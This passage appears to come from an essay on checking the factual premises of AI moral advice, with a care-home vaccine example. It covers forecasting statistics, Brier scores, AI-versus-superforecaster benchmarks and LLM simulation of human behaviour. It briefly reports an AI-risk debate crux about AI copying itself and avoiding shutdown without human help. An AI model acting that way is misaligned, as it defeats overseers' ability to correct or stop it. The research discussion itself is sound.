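Even a randomized trial assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. If the authority publishes the forecast of 300 resignations, managers might offer bonuses to keep staff, or the union might take the figure as a target.

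According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued, before he helped found game theory, that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Traffic forecasts can do this when drivers avoid the road that is supposed to be busy. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that some forecast can still come true after everyone has reacted to it, as long as the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. Suppose that for every two resignations added to the published forecast, managers work harder and prevent one, so that the true number is 450 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 400 leads to 250 resignations and a forecast of 100 leads to 400, but a forecast of 300 leads to exactly 300.

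In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) builds on a 2020 theory by Perdomo and colleagues and shows that a forecaster can efficiently use data to find predictions that are calibrated even when people react to them abruptly. Predictions are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events with a forecast of 30% happen 30% of the time. But Perdomo also proves that predictions can meet a very strict version of this standard and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

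The system could publish, for each of the 100 homes, the probability that the requirement will force it to close. If it gave every home 50%, families might move their relatives out, staff might look for other jobs, and 50 homes might close. If it gave every home 5%, there might be no panic, and 5 might close. Both sets of forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated, but the 50% forecasts would be useless for predicting which homes will close and would have caused 45 more closures. A tester who looked only at calibration would rate the two sets equally.

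A tester can avoid part of this problem by sealing the forecasts until the results are in, but this doesn't work for forecasts the authority means to act on. If the system warns that understaffing will kill 40 residents, the authority may hire agency nurses, and the warning will look wrong when nobody dies. The director should write down what the warning assumed, in this case that the authority would hire no extra nurses, and shouldn't count the warning as a mistake if the authority then hired them.

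### Rare harms

Forecasts about rare events can take thousands of cases to check. Suppose the system predicts that fewer than 1 worker in 1,000 will have a severe reaction to the vaccine, and the authority vaccinates 300 workers without a severe reaction. This is only weak evidence for the forecast, because a group of 300 could easily have no severe reactions even if the true rate were 2 in 1,000.

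The calculation is short, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets it out for small medical trials. If each person independently has a risk p, the probability that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm is usually taken to be the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

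The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 workers and no severe reactions, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100. To lower that limit to 1 in 1,000, the authority would need about 3,000 workers with no severe reactions.

Drug regulators use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also assumes that cases are independent, so the director learns much less about the next batch if all 3,000 workers received the same one.

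Many workers have been vaccinated, but if the harm would affect a whole authority, such as a strike that closes every home, each authority that adopts the requirement is only one case. To bound the risk at 1 in 1,000, the director would need about 3,000 comparable authorities that had adopted the requirement without a strike.

Ordinary scoring barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who says 1 in 100 can expect a Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who gives the correct risk. Yet a tenfold error in the chance of a disaster could easily reverse a moral recommendation.

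A tester can run a simulated world until enough disasters happen to check predictions about them. Lee and colleagues report that models were badly overconfident about the finances of their simulated civilizations. Each model estimated a treasury level that its civilization had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the longest forecasts, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. If language models underestimate real disasters in a similar way, a good record on common events would hide the error.

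### Effects too distant to score

A care worker who resigns over the vaccine requirement may move to another city, meet someone there and have children who would otherwise never have existed. Those children will have children of their own, so the requirement's effects will continue for centuries, and people will be able to trace almost none of them. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. If people don't know the overall consequences of anything they do, consequentialism gives them no guidance, and Lenman thinks an adequate moral theory must provide it.

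A common reply is that completely unknown effects shouldn't change the decision. The worker's descendants might include a great doctor or a tyrant, but there is no more reason to expect either if she resigns than if she stays. These possibilities cancel out in the expected score, so the decision depends on the known effects. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, gives a version of this reply and adds that what matters is a separate question from what anyone can track. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which is reason enough to follow them.

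Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, accepts the canceling argument for what she calls simple cases, such as the worker's unknowable descendants. She thinks complex cases, where there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them, are a real problem. The care-home requirement seems to be a complex case. It might make vaccination feel normal and raise uptake for a generation, or it might cause resentment and lower uptake.

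Suppose either effect would amount to 1,000 lives over thirty years. If the two are equally likely, they cancel, and the system's score stays at +5. But if resentment has a 51% chance and normality 49%, the expected loss is 20 lives, four times the net benefit. The verdict then depends on whether a probability is 49% or 51%, and no conceivable record of forecasts could establish which it is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

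Even the milder version is a problem for a tester, because the director might confirm the forecasts of deaths and resignations exactly and still have checked only the part of the total that matters least. People whose verdicts don't depend on distant effects avoid this problem. Someone who thinks the authority's first duty is to its present residents, for example, can give those effects little or no weight. The board can adopt that value premise openly, but it shouldn't do so just because it makes the forecasts easier to check.

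### What short-run questions can settle about AI risk

If people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about the next few years, we can soon find out who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they do in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), using the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

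It brought together 11 people who were worried about this risk, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 who weren't. The sceptics were two such experts and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Several of those who changed their estimates gave reasons unconnected with the debate. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

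The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these would be resolved by 2030. The institute could calculate how much disagreement would remain on average after each crux was resolved, based on how likely participants thought each answer was and how far it would move them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, a reduction of about 5%.

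It may be unfair to expect much more from one question. The institute says that if a single near-term question could settle the matter, the two sides would probably already disagree less. Several questions together might close more of the gap, but the institute didn't know how far their answers would overlap. The two groups' best questions were mostly different. The worried group would learn most from questions about progress in making AI systems do what their developers intend, and the sceptics from questions about lethal new technologies or AI systems visibly seeking power.

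The sceptics and the worried group disagreed almost entirely about facts. Estimating the chance of extinction doesn't require weighing one value against another, and whether to pause AI development could easily depend on whether that chance is 20% or 0.12%. Yet the best available check would barely have changed either group's estimate, partly because they disagreed about timing. When asked about a range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%.

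A tester might instead ask which side forecasts better in general, and trust that side's predictions about 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports an early attempt, using a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and with so little difference in skill, a correlation would be hard to detect. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which may make it easier to tell skill from luck.

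## How accurately AI systems predict events and the effects of policies

Most of the predictions that a tester can check are about near-future events or policies that have been tested in trials. AI systems now have a public record on both. Interpreting that record takes some care with statistics, because luck can easily make one forecaster look more skilled than another.

### What a forecast scores

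Suppose the system gives an 80% chance that more than 800 care workers will leave by the summer. If more than 800 leave, its Brier score on that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If 800 or fewer leave, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes that the probability is p but states q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

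The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by stating 70% and a worse score of 0.25 by stating 90%. If the gap were not squared, the expected score would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration.

A good score depends on more than calibration. Suppose flu breaks out in 20 of the authority's 100 homes. One forecaster gave every home a 20% chance, which was perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding where to send extra nurses, and scored 0.16. A second gave 80% to 20 homes, 16 of which had outbreaks, and 5% to the other 80, four of which did. This forecaster was also perfectly calibrated but got a better score, 0.07, by separating the homes at high risk from those at low risk. A third picked out the same 20 homes but gave them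 100% and the rest 0%, and still scored 0.08 despite being overconfident. Anyone who notices the overconfidence can correct it by reading 100% as 80% and 0% as 5%. No such adjustment would make the first forecaster useful, because every home got the same forecast.

### How many questions it takes

To compare how well two systems forecast, a tester can give both the same questions and average the differences between their Brier scores. Suppose the true average difference is 0.01 and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.15. The average over n questions then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 0.15/√n. With 100 questions this is 0.015, which is larger than the true difference.

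By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if two equally good forecasters would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The observed gap then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of observing such a gap, the true one has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. So

n = (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.01)² = 42² = 1,764

Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions. Even a gap of 0.01 matters, because by the formula for the expected score, it is the penalty for being 10 percentage points away from the true probability on every question. No authority will collect 1,764 forecasts about its own policies, so the director has to rely mainly on other people's records on other subjects.

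Published comparisons often use far fewer questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) covers 16. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, compared them with prices on the betting site Polymarket. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead of 0.015 would have shrunk to about 0.004.

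### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organized the debate about AI risk, also runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Every two weeks, ForecastBench sets 500 new questions. Software generates half of them from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting sites. Examples in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* include whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties within four months, and whether anyone will set foot on Mars by 2030.

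In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, which can't be forecast just by looking up how often something has happened before.

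"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind entries, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill or with a real difference that the comparison was too small to detect.

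The comparison is also indirect. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recalculated these scores from public data in August. The superforecasters had beaten the market price by 0.0173 on 57 questions, and Cassi's system had beaten it by 0.0220, a difference of 0.0047. With a standard deviation of 0.15, it would take about 8,000 questions to establish a difference that small, even if both sides had answered the same ones.

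Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems have kept improving while the human score dates from 2024. The superforecasters who set that score worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and keep revising their forecasts, and randomized research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, mostly reward access to data. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a survey respondent's point that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

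Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but its objections seem fair, and the institute itself says its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time. The institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for the fall of 2026, but no results seem to be public yet.

For the director, there is a more serious problem. Each market question comes with a market price recorded ten days before forecasts are due, and forecasters can simply copy it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. When Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better, after a correction for the number of entries tested. (Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass if it were the only one tested.)

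ForecastBench has also run its own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also saw prices, so seeing them didn't give the models an unfair advantage. But there is no betting market on how many care workers will resign, and a good score on questions with a market price is weak evidence of how well a system would do without one.

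Scores from different months can't be compared directly. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, though their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the whole drop to the scale, which shifts as the pool of questions gets harder.

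### Professionals and bots on the same questions

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids several of these problems because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week. Wilson (2026) describes the spring season in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Ten professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

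The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the humans gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for every season so far. The last column of the table converts each average into a typical pair of forecasts.

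| Season | Bots' average score | If professionals gave the outcome 50%, bots gave it |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is far from statistically significant, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time if the two teams were equally good. In July, Good Judgment cited the Metaculus professionals' record of winning every season by a large margin, but the two 2026 results have made that argument out of date. The best individual humans may still have an edge. Professionals took six of the top ten individual places in the summer, including the top four, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock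 Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer tournament in August. A year earlier de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. That is a high standard, since the director's realistic alternative is a guess by the personnel department, not by ten professional forecasters. A director who types a question into a chatbot shouldn't expect the same accuracy, because the best systems do more than a chatbot. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is irrelevant or out of date, and combines forecasts from several models. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which do one search and use one standard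 prompt, came 18th out of 173 in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't help much either. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

### Why tests on past events flatter a model

Waiting for events is slow, so the director might prefer to ask the system about vaccination requirements that other authorities imposed years ago and compare its answers with what happened. But the system's training data may include those outcomes, so correct answers may reflect recall rather than prediction.

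*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study from the San Francisco Federal Reserve and two universities, measured how much difference this makes. From May 2024 to June 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour to forecast American inflation for the current month and the next twelve. Later they asked the same model to pretend the current date fell between 2019 and April 2024, and to use no information from after that date. They compared its current-month estimates with those of the Cleveland Federal Reserve, which publishes a daily estimate before the official figure comes out.

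Testing the model only on dates before its knowledge ended, which OpenAI had said was in April 2023, would have made it look more accurate than it was at real forecasting. On pretend dates before then, its mean squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. On pretend dates in the following year it was 12.8 times as large, and on the real forecasts it was 7.3 times as large. The model got the direction of change wrong in 24% of months before the cutoff and in 54% of months in the real forecasts.

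One set of forecasts suggests that the model had learned the outcome from its training data. When the researchers told the model that it was May 2021 and asked for inflation a year ahead, 17.5% of its answers were 8.6%. Inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the previous ten years. The actual figure for May 2022 was 8.53%.

Part of the drop in accuracy may instead have occurred because the model couldn't search the internet and knew less about the economy of 2024 than about the economy of 2019. Supplying search results made its forecasts move more, but not necessarily in the right direction. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tested more directly whether models obey an instruction to ignore what they know. They gave each model some economic statistics, told it to use no other knowledge from after a certain date, and asked for a forecast. Then they changed only the date on which the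 model was supposedly forecasting, moving it to well after the model's release. An obedient model would have given the same forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, but newer models are trained on more text, so there is no reason to expect the problem of outcomes appearing in the training data to go away. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid it by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. The other solution is to test models on results that became public only after their training ended.

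### Predicting the results of trials

The care-home advice depends on what the requirement would change. A system can be good at predicting events without being good at predicting the effects of a policy, as was the case with the models that forecast shop sales. Randomized trials are the best available check on such causal premises, because each one provides a published measurement of a policy's effect to compare with a system's prediction.

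In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) ran this test on a large scale. Economists often publish a detailed plan of a trial before they have results. Vivalt collected the plans of 39 studies, 37 of them randomized, whose findings first appeared in 2026. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the plans, without seeing the findings, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. One question was how much a shop's new pricing scheme would change the share of visitors who buy something.

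This produced 14,103 questions, most with no clear counterpart in the finished papers. Vivalt matched 5,307 of them to reported results and could express 3,171 on a common scale. A further review, done without looking at the forecasts, removed matches where the paper's result answered a materially different question. After a few other exclusions, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The models received the plan and the questions but had no internet access. Each model was tested only on papers released after its training data ended, which for GPT-6 Astra meant 862 questions from 21 papers released since May.

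The table compares GPT-6 Astra's errors with those of simpler methods on a common scale, the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. If workers' sick days have an SD of 10, a policy that saves each worker one sick day has an effect of 0.1 SD.

| Method | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
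| Always predicting no effect | not given | not given | 0.040 |
| Earlier studies of the same treatment and outcome | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The last row comes from an older collection of development studies, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The second row is the most demanding comparison, because that method uses results that no real forecaster would have had at the time. Some of GPT-6 Astra's remaining error comes from the trials themselves, which measure effects with some chance error. Where Vivalt could subtract this chance error, the model's mean squared error fell to about 0.015.

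In the care-home case, suppose that 5% of workers would leave anyway. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p(1 − p)), which here is about 0.22, so an error of 0.053 SD is about 1.2 percentage points, or 116 of the authority's 10,000 workers. If the forecast of 300 resignations were wrong by that much, the true number would be between 184 and 416, and the verdict would not change. The true number would pass the break-even point of 600 only if the forecast were too low by more than about 0.14 SD. Errors that large can't be very rare, because GPT-6 Astra's average error was nearly twice its median, which means that a minority of its forecasts were badly wrong.

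The models gave some indication in advance of which forecasts those were. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, but for GPT-5.1, the oldest, it did so only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges also tended to have larger errors. The ranges showed much less overconfidence than Lee and colleagues found in the computer game, so the director should ask for a range and check whether 600 falls inside it.

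Leakage is a smaller worry here than in the inflation study. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each result in talks, abstracts and news reports, and asked the models whether they recognized any of the results. They recognized none in the final sample, though they recognized some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded. Each model still predicted better than the average of the other papers after Vivalt removed the half of the papers that the model had predicted best, the ones most likely to have leaked.

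The sample is a bigger limitation. The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, and forecasts about the same trial tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide much less independent evidence than 862 unrelated questions would. A few papers account for most of the error. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to predict, and the models did tend to do better when the plans were longer. This may be because fuller descriptions improve forecasts, in which case the director should tell the system about pay, local job vacancies and the terms of the requirement. It may also be because careful researchers study more predictable things.

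Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with people, so the results don't show whether a human expert would have done better on the same trials. Policies that cause the fiercest moral arguments, including compulsory ones, are probably underrepresented, because economists can run trials only on policies that somebody will let them assign at random. The two studies that weren't randomized were on banning phones in schools and on stopping people from buying sugary drinks with food benefits. They resemble the care-home requirement more than most of the others do, but two studies are too few to show whether the models do worse on bans.

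### Guessing at present facts

Advice also depends on settled facts, such as what the law requires or what a contract contains. A language model that lacks such a fact can decline to answer or make up an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* includes a test, AA-Omniscience, that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

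A model with a low share doesn't necessarily give fewer wrong answers, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to get wrong. Suppose the director asks 100 questions about employment law. A model that answers 90 correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest makes six errors. A model that answers only 50 correctly and gives wrong answers to 12% of the rest also makes six. But the second model declines to answer 44 questions, which shows the director what to look up, while the first declines only four.

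A wrong answer of this kind can do more damage than a poor forecast. If the system wrongly states that every worker's contract contains a vaccination clause, the director may dismiss the objection that workers never agreed to the requirement. If it wrongly states that 90% of the staff have already had the vaccine, its forecast of resignations will be too low, even if it generally forecasts well. These premises are usually the easiest to check. The director can read the contracts, or give them to the system and ask it to point to the clause. When there are too many facts to check them all, the director can ask the system for a probability for each one, check a random sample, and calculate the system's Brier score without waiting for future events.

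## How accurately AI systems predict people's reactions

Many of the factual premises in moral advice are predictions about how people will react, such as the forecast of 300 resignations. A predicted reaction can affect a verdict in three ways, and a tester needs to know which one applies.

A reaction can have further effects, as when workers resign and residents die because the homes are short of staff. A reaction can also matter in itself. If managers read out the names of unvaccinated workers at a staff meeting, some of those workers will feel humiliated, which is bad even if none of them leaves. Refusal of consent can also matter in itself, because many people think it wrong to do something to a person who would refuse it, however well it turns out. Another kind of reaction is approval of the verdict, as when the system predicts that 80% of the public would support compulsory vaccination.

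A recommendation isn't right just because an AI system expects most people to endorse it. Large majorities have approved of imprisoning men for homosexuality. A board can still have reasons to care about approval, because a popular rule will probably cause fewer resignations, or because its members think staff should have a say in how the homes treat them. The argument should include both reasons as premises.

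### Which message will persuade people

Suppose the director hopes to avoid making the vaccine compulsory and asks the system which of five leaflets would persuade the most workers to accept it. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of prediction on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. GPT-4 answered the survey questions as a range of imaginary Americans in each experimental condition. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers in two conditions.

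These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier draft of the same work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just repeating results from its training data. In 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

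A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but it doesn't measure whether the model got their size right. If three leaflets persuade 1%, 2% and 3% of workers and the system predicts 2%, 4% and 6%, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is double the real effect. GPT-4 made roughly this error. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, it estimated effects at about double their real size, and averaging its predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. The director could safely use such a system to pick a leaflet, but would have to correct its forecast before deciding whether persuasion would make compulsion unnecessary, because that depends on the size of the effect. Halving the forecast would be a reasonable start, though a newer model or a different kind of experiment could need a very different correction.

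### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Most users can't compare a system's predicted effects with real ones because nobody has run the experiment yet, so they often check whether the simulated people give realistic answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether this check is a good substitute.

A system can predict fairly accurately how many people will accept a recommendation with and without an intervention, and still misjudge the intervention's effect. If 60% of workers would accept the vaccine without a leaflet and 62% with one, a system that predicts 58% and 64% is only 2 points off each time, but it predicts that the leaflet raises acceptance by 6 points when the true increase is 2.

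Li and Ji tested three small models on data from an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Participants received either one of 11 interventions about climate change, such as writing a letter to future generations, or none. The experiment measured their belief in climate change, their support for climate policies, and how many trees (up to eight) they earned by doing a task. The models answered as each participant, given details such as age, education and politics. On a 100-point scale, their answers differed from the real ones by about 25 points on average. Simple regressions fitted to human data did only slightly better, at 23 to 24 points. But the models' predictions of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' predictions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting effects was only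 0.10.

Showing the models the real answers of six similar people made the simulated answers more realistic in all three models, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. A different prompt, which led the model step by step from a person's values to their behaviour, improved the predicted effects in eight of nine comparisons but did not consistently make the answers more realistic. A user who chose a prompt only for its realism could therefore have made the predicted effects less accurate.

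The models made their largest errors in predicting tree planting. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly (0.11) with the number of trees earned. In one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, and with the step-by-step prompt it was 0.75. The models seem to have inferred what people would do partly from what they would say. When the researchers reversed the persuasive content of an intervention, the predicted effect on beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effect on tree planting followed no consistent pattern. Difficulty predicting actions is a serious weakness when the question is whether people will resign, since a care worker may say in a survey that she will resign and then stay because she needs the money.

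All three models were small and are now out of date, and the experiments were all about climate change. In the economic trials described earlier, Vivalt used newer models and asked them for the effects directly instead of simulating each participant, so Li and Ji's results aren't evidence against that method. They do mean that a director shouldn't trust a simulated workforce just because its members sound like care workers.

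### Forecasting how users respond to new rules

A rule change on a social media platform is more like the care-home requirement than a leaflet is. Weibo, a Chinese platform, lets users attach corrective notes to misleading posts, and has changed the rules for these notes several times. In May 2025, for example, it began paying between 5 and 50 yuan for eligible notes. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) turned five of these changes into 40 questions. Each question asked whether a measure, such as the number of notes users submitted, would rise, fall or stay within 20% of its expected level. Four language models and 12 people familiar with the notes answered using the same material, all of which predated the change.

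GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right, while the average human forecaster got 50.0%. The other three models scored between 39% and 53%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because "rise" was the right answer to 16 of the 40 questions, so always giving that answer would have scored 40%.

GPT-6 Astra's lead is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. The 40 questions concern only five rule changes, so the answers aren't independent. All five changes were made before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the model may have had access to some of the outcomes. The human score is an average of individual scores, and the 12 forecasters might have done better by combining their answers. The "expected level" was extrapolated from earlier activity, so if an unrelated scandal brought in more notes, the increase would have been attributed to the new rule.

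Fan and colleagues also used the models to simulate Weibo's contributors and forecast daily activity. The correlations between forecast and actual activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, so the simulations captured almost none of the daily pattern. Some of the error may come from the simulation rather than the language models. Timing would matter in the care homes, which might cope with 300 resignations over six months but not with 300 in the same week.

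### How much data a model's knowledge is worth

A director who is unsure whether to rely on the system could collect data instead. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a way to compare the two. They ask how many people's data an ordinary statistical algorithm would need before it predicted as well as the language model, and call that number the model's equivalent sample size. In symbols,

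N* = min{N : e(N) ≤ e(LLM)}

where e(N) is the algorithm's expected error after training on N people and e(LLM) is the language model's error. If no amount of data is enough for the algorithm to catch up, the equivalent sample size is infinite.

The researchers applied this to a long-running survey of American households. They described each person to GPT-4 in a paragraph, with details such as age, job, education and religion, and asked it to predict one more fact about them. For comparison, they trained two common kinds of algorithm, random forests and penalized regressions, on samples of increasing size. The last two columns of the table give lower limits, with 95% confidence.

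| What GPT-4 predicted | GPT-4's error | Sample size against random forest | Sample size against regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 24% wrong | at least 590 | at least 676 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 41 | at least 59 |
| Hourly wage | typically $12.50 | at least 17 | at least 20 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

GPT-4 predicted smoking about as accurately as home ownership, yet its knowledge of home ownership was as useful as data from hundreds of people, while its knowledge of smoking may have been no use at all. This is probably because most people don't smoke. An algorithm with data from only one person, who probably doesn't smoke, will predict that nobody does and will usually be right. The percentage of correct predictions doesn't capture this difference because it doesn't account for how hard the question was.

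If the system's equivalent sample size for predicting which care workers leave were 50, records of a few hundred workers from an employer with a similar rule would probably predict better than the system. But the figure is specific to the model, the wording of the prompt and the algorithm. Calculating it also requires real data, so the director would have to use a figure that someone else had measured for a similar question. GPT-4 is old, and the figures for current models may be much higher.

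### What people in general find acceptable

Predicting that workers will find something humiliating requires knowing the norms they live by. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 how socially appropriate people would find the behaviour in 555 everyday scenarios. Its answers explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings (a correlation of 0.94). GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than individual people did.

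That comparison somewhat favours the model, because it can aim for the average view, while people with unusual views are far from the average even if they know what others think. Still, a system this good at everyday norms should be able to warn a manager that reading out the names of unvaccinated staff will strike most people as humiliating. A tester can check such a warning by asking a sample of the staff.

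The average reaction is a poor guide to any one person's reaction. A few workers may not mind the announcement at all, while one may find it unbearable. If workers' ratings of the announcement on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a system that predicts the average exactly will still miss a typical worker's rating by about 20 points.

### One person's wishes

Some decisions depend on what a single person would want. A resident with advanced dementia can't say whether she would accept a feeding tube, so doctors usually ask her relatives what she would have chosen. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies that tested how well surrogates, the relatives or others who would decide for a patient, could predict which treatments the patient said they would want in imagined situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were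 no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed their wishes with them.

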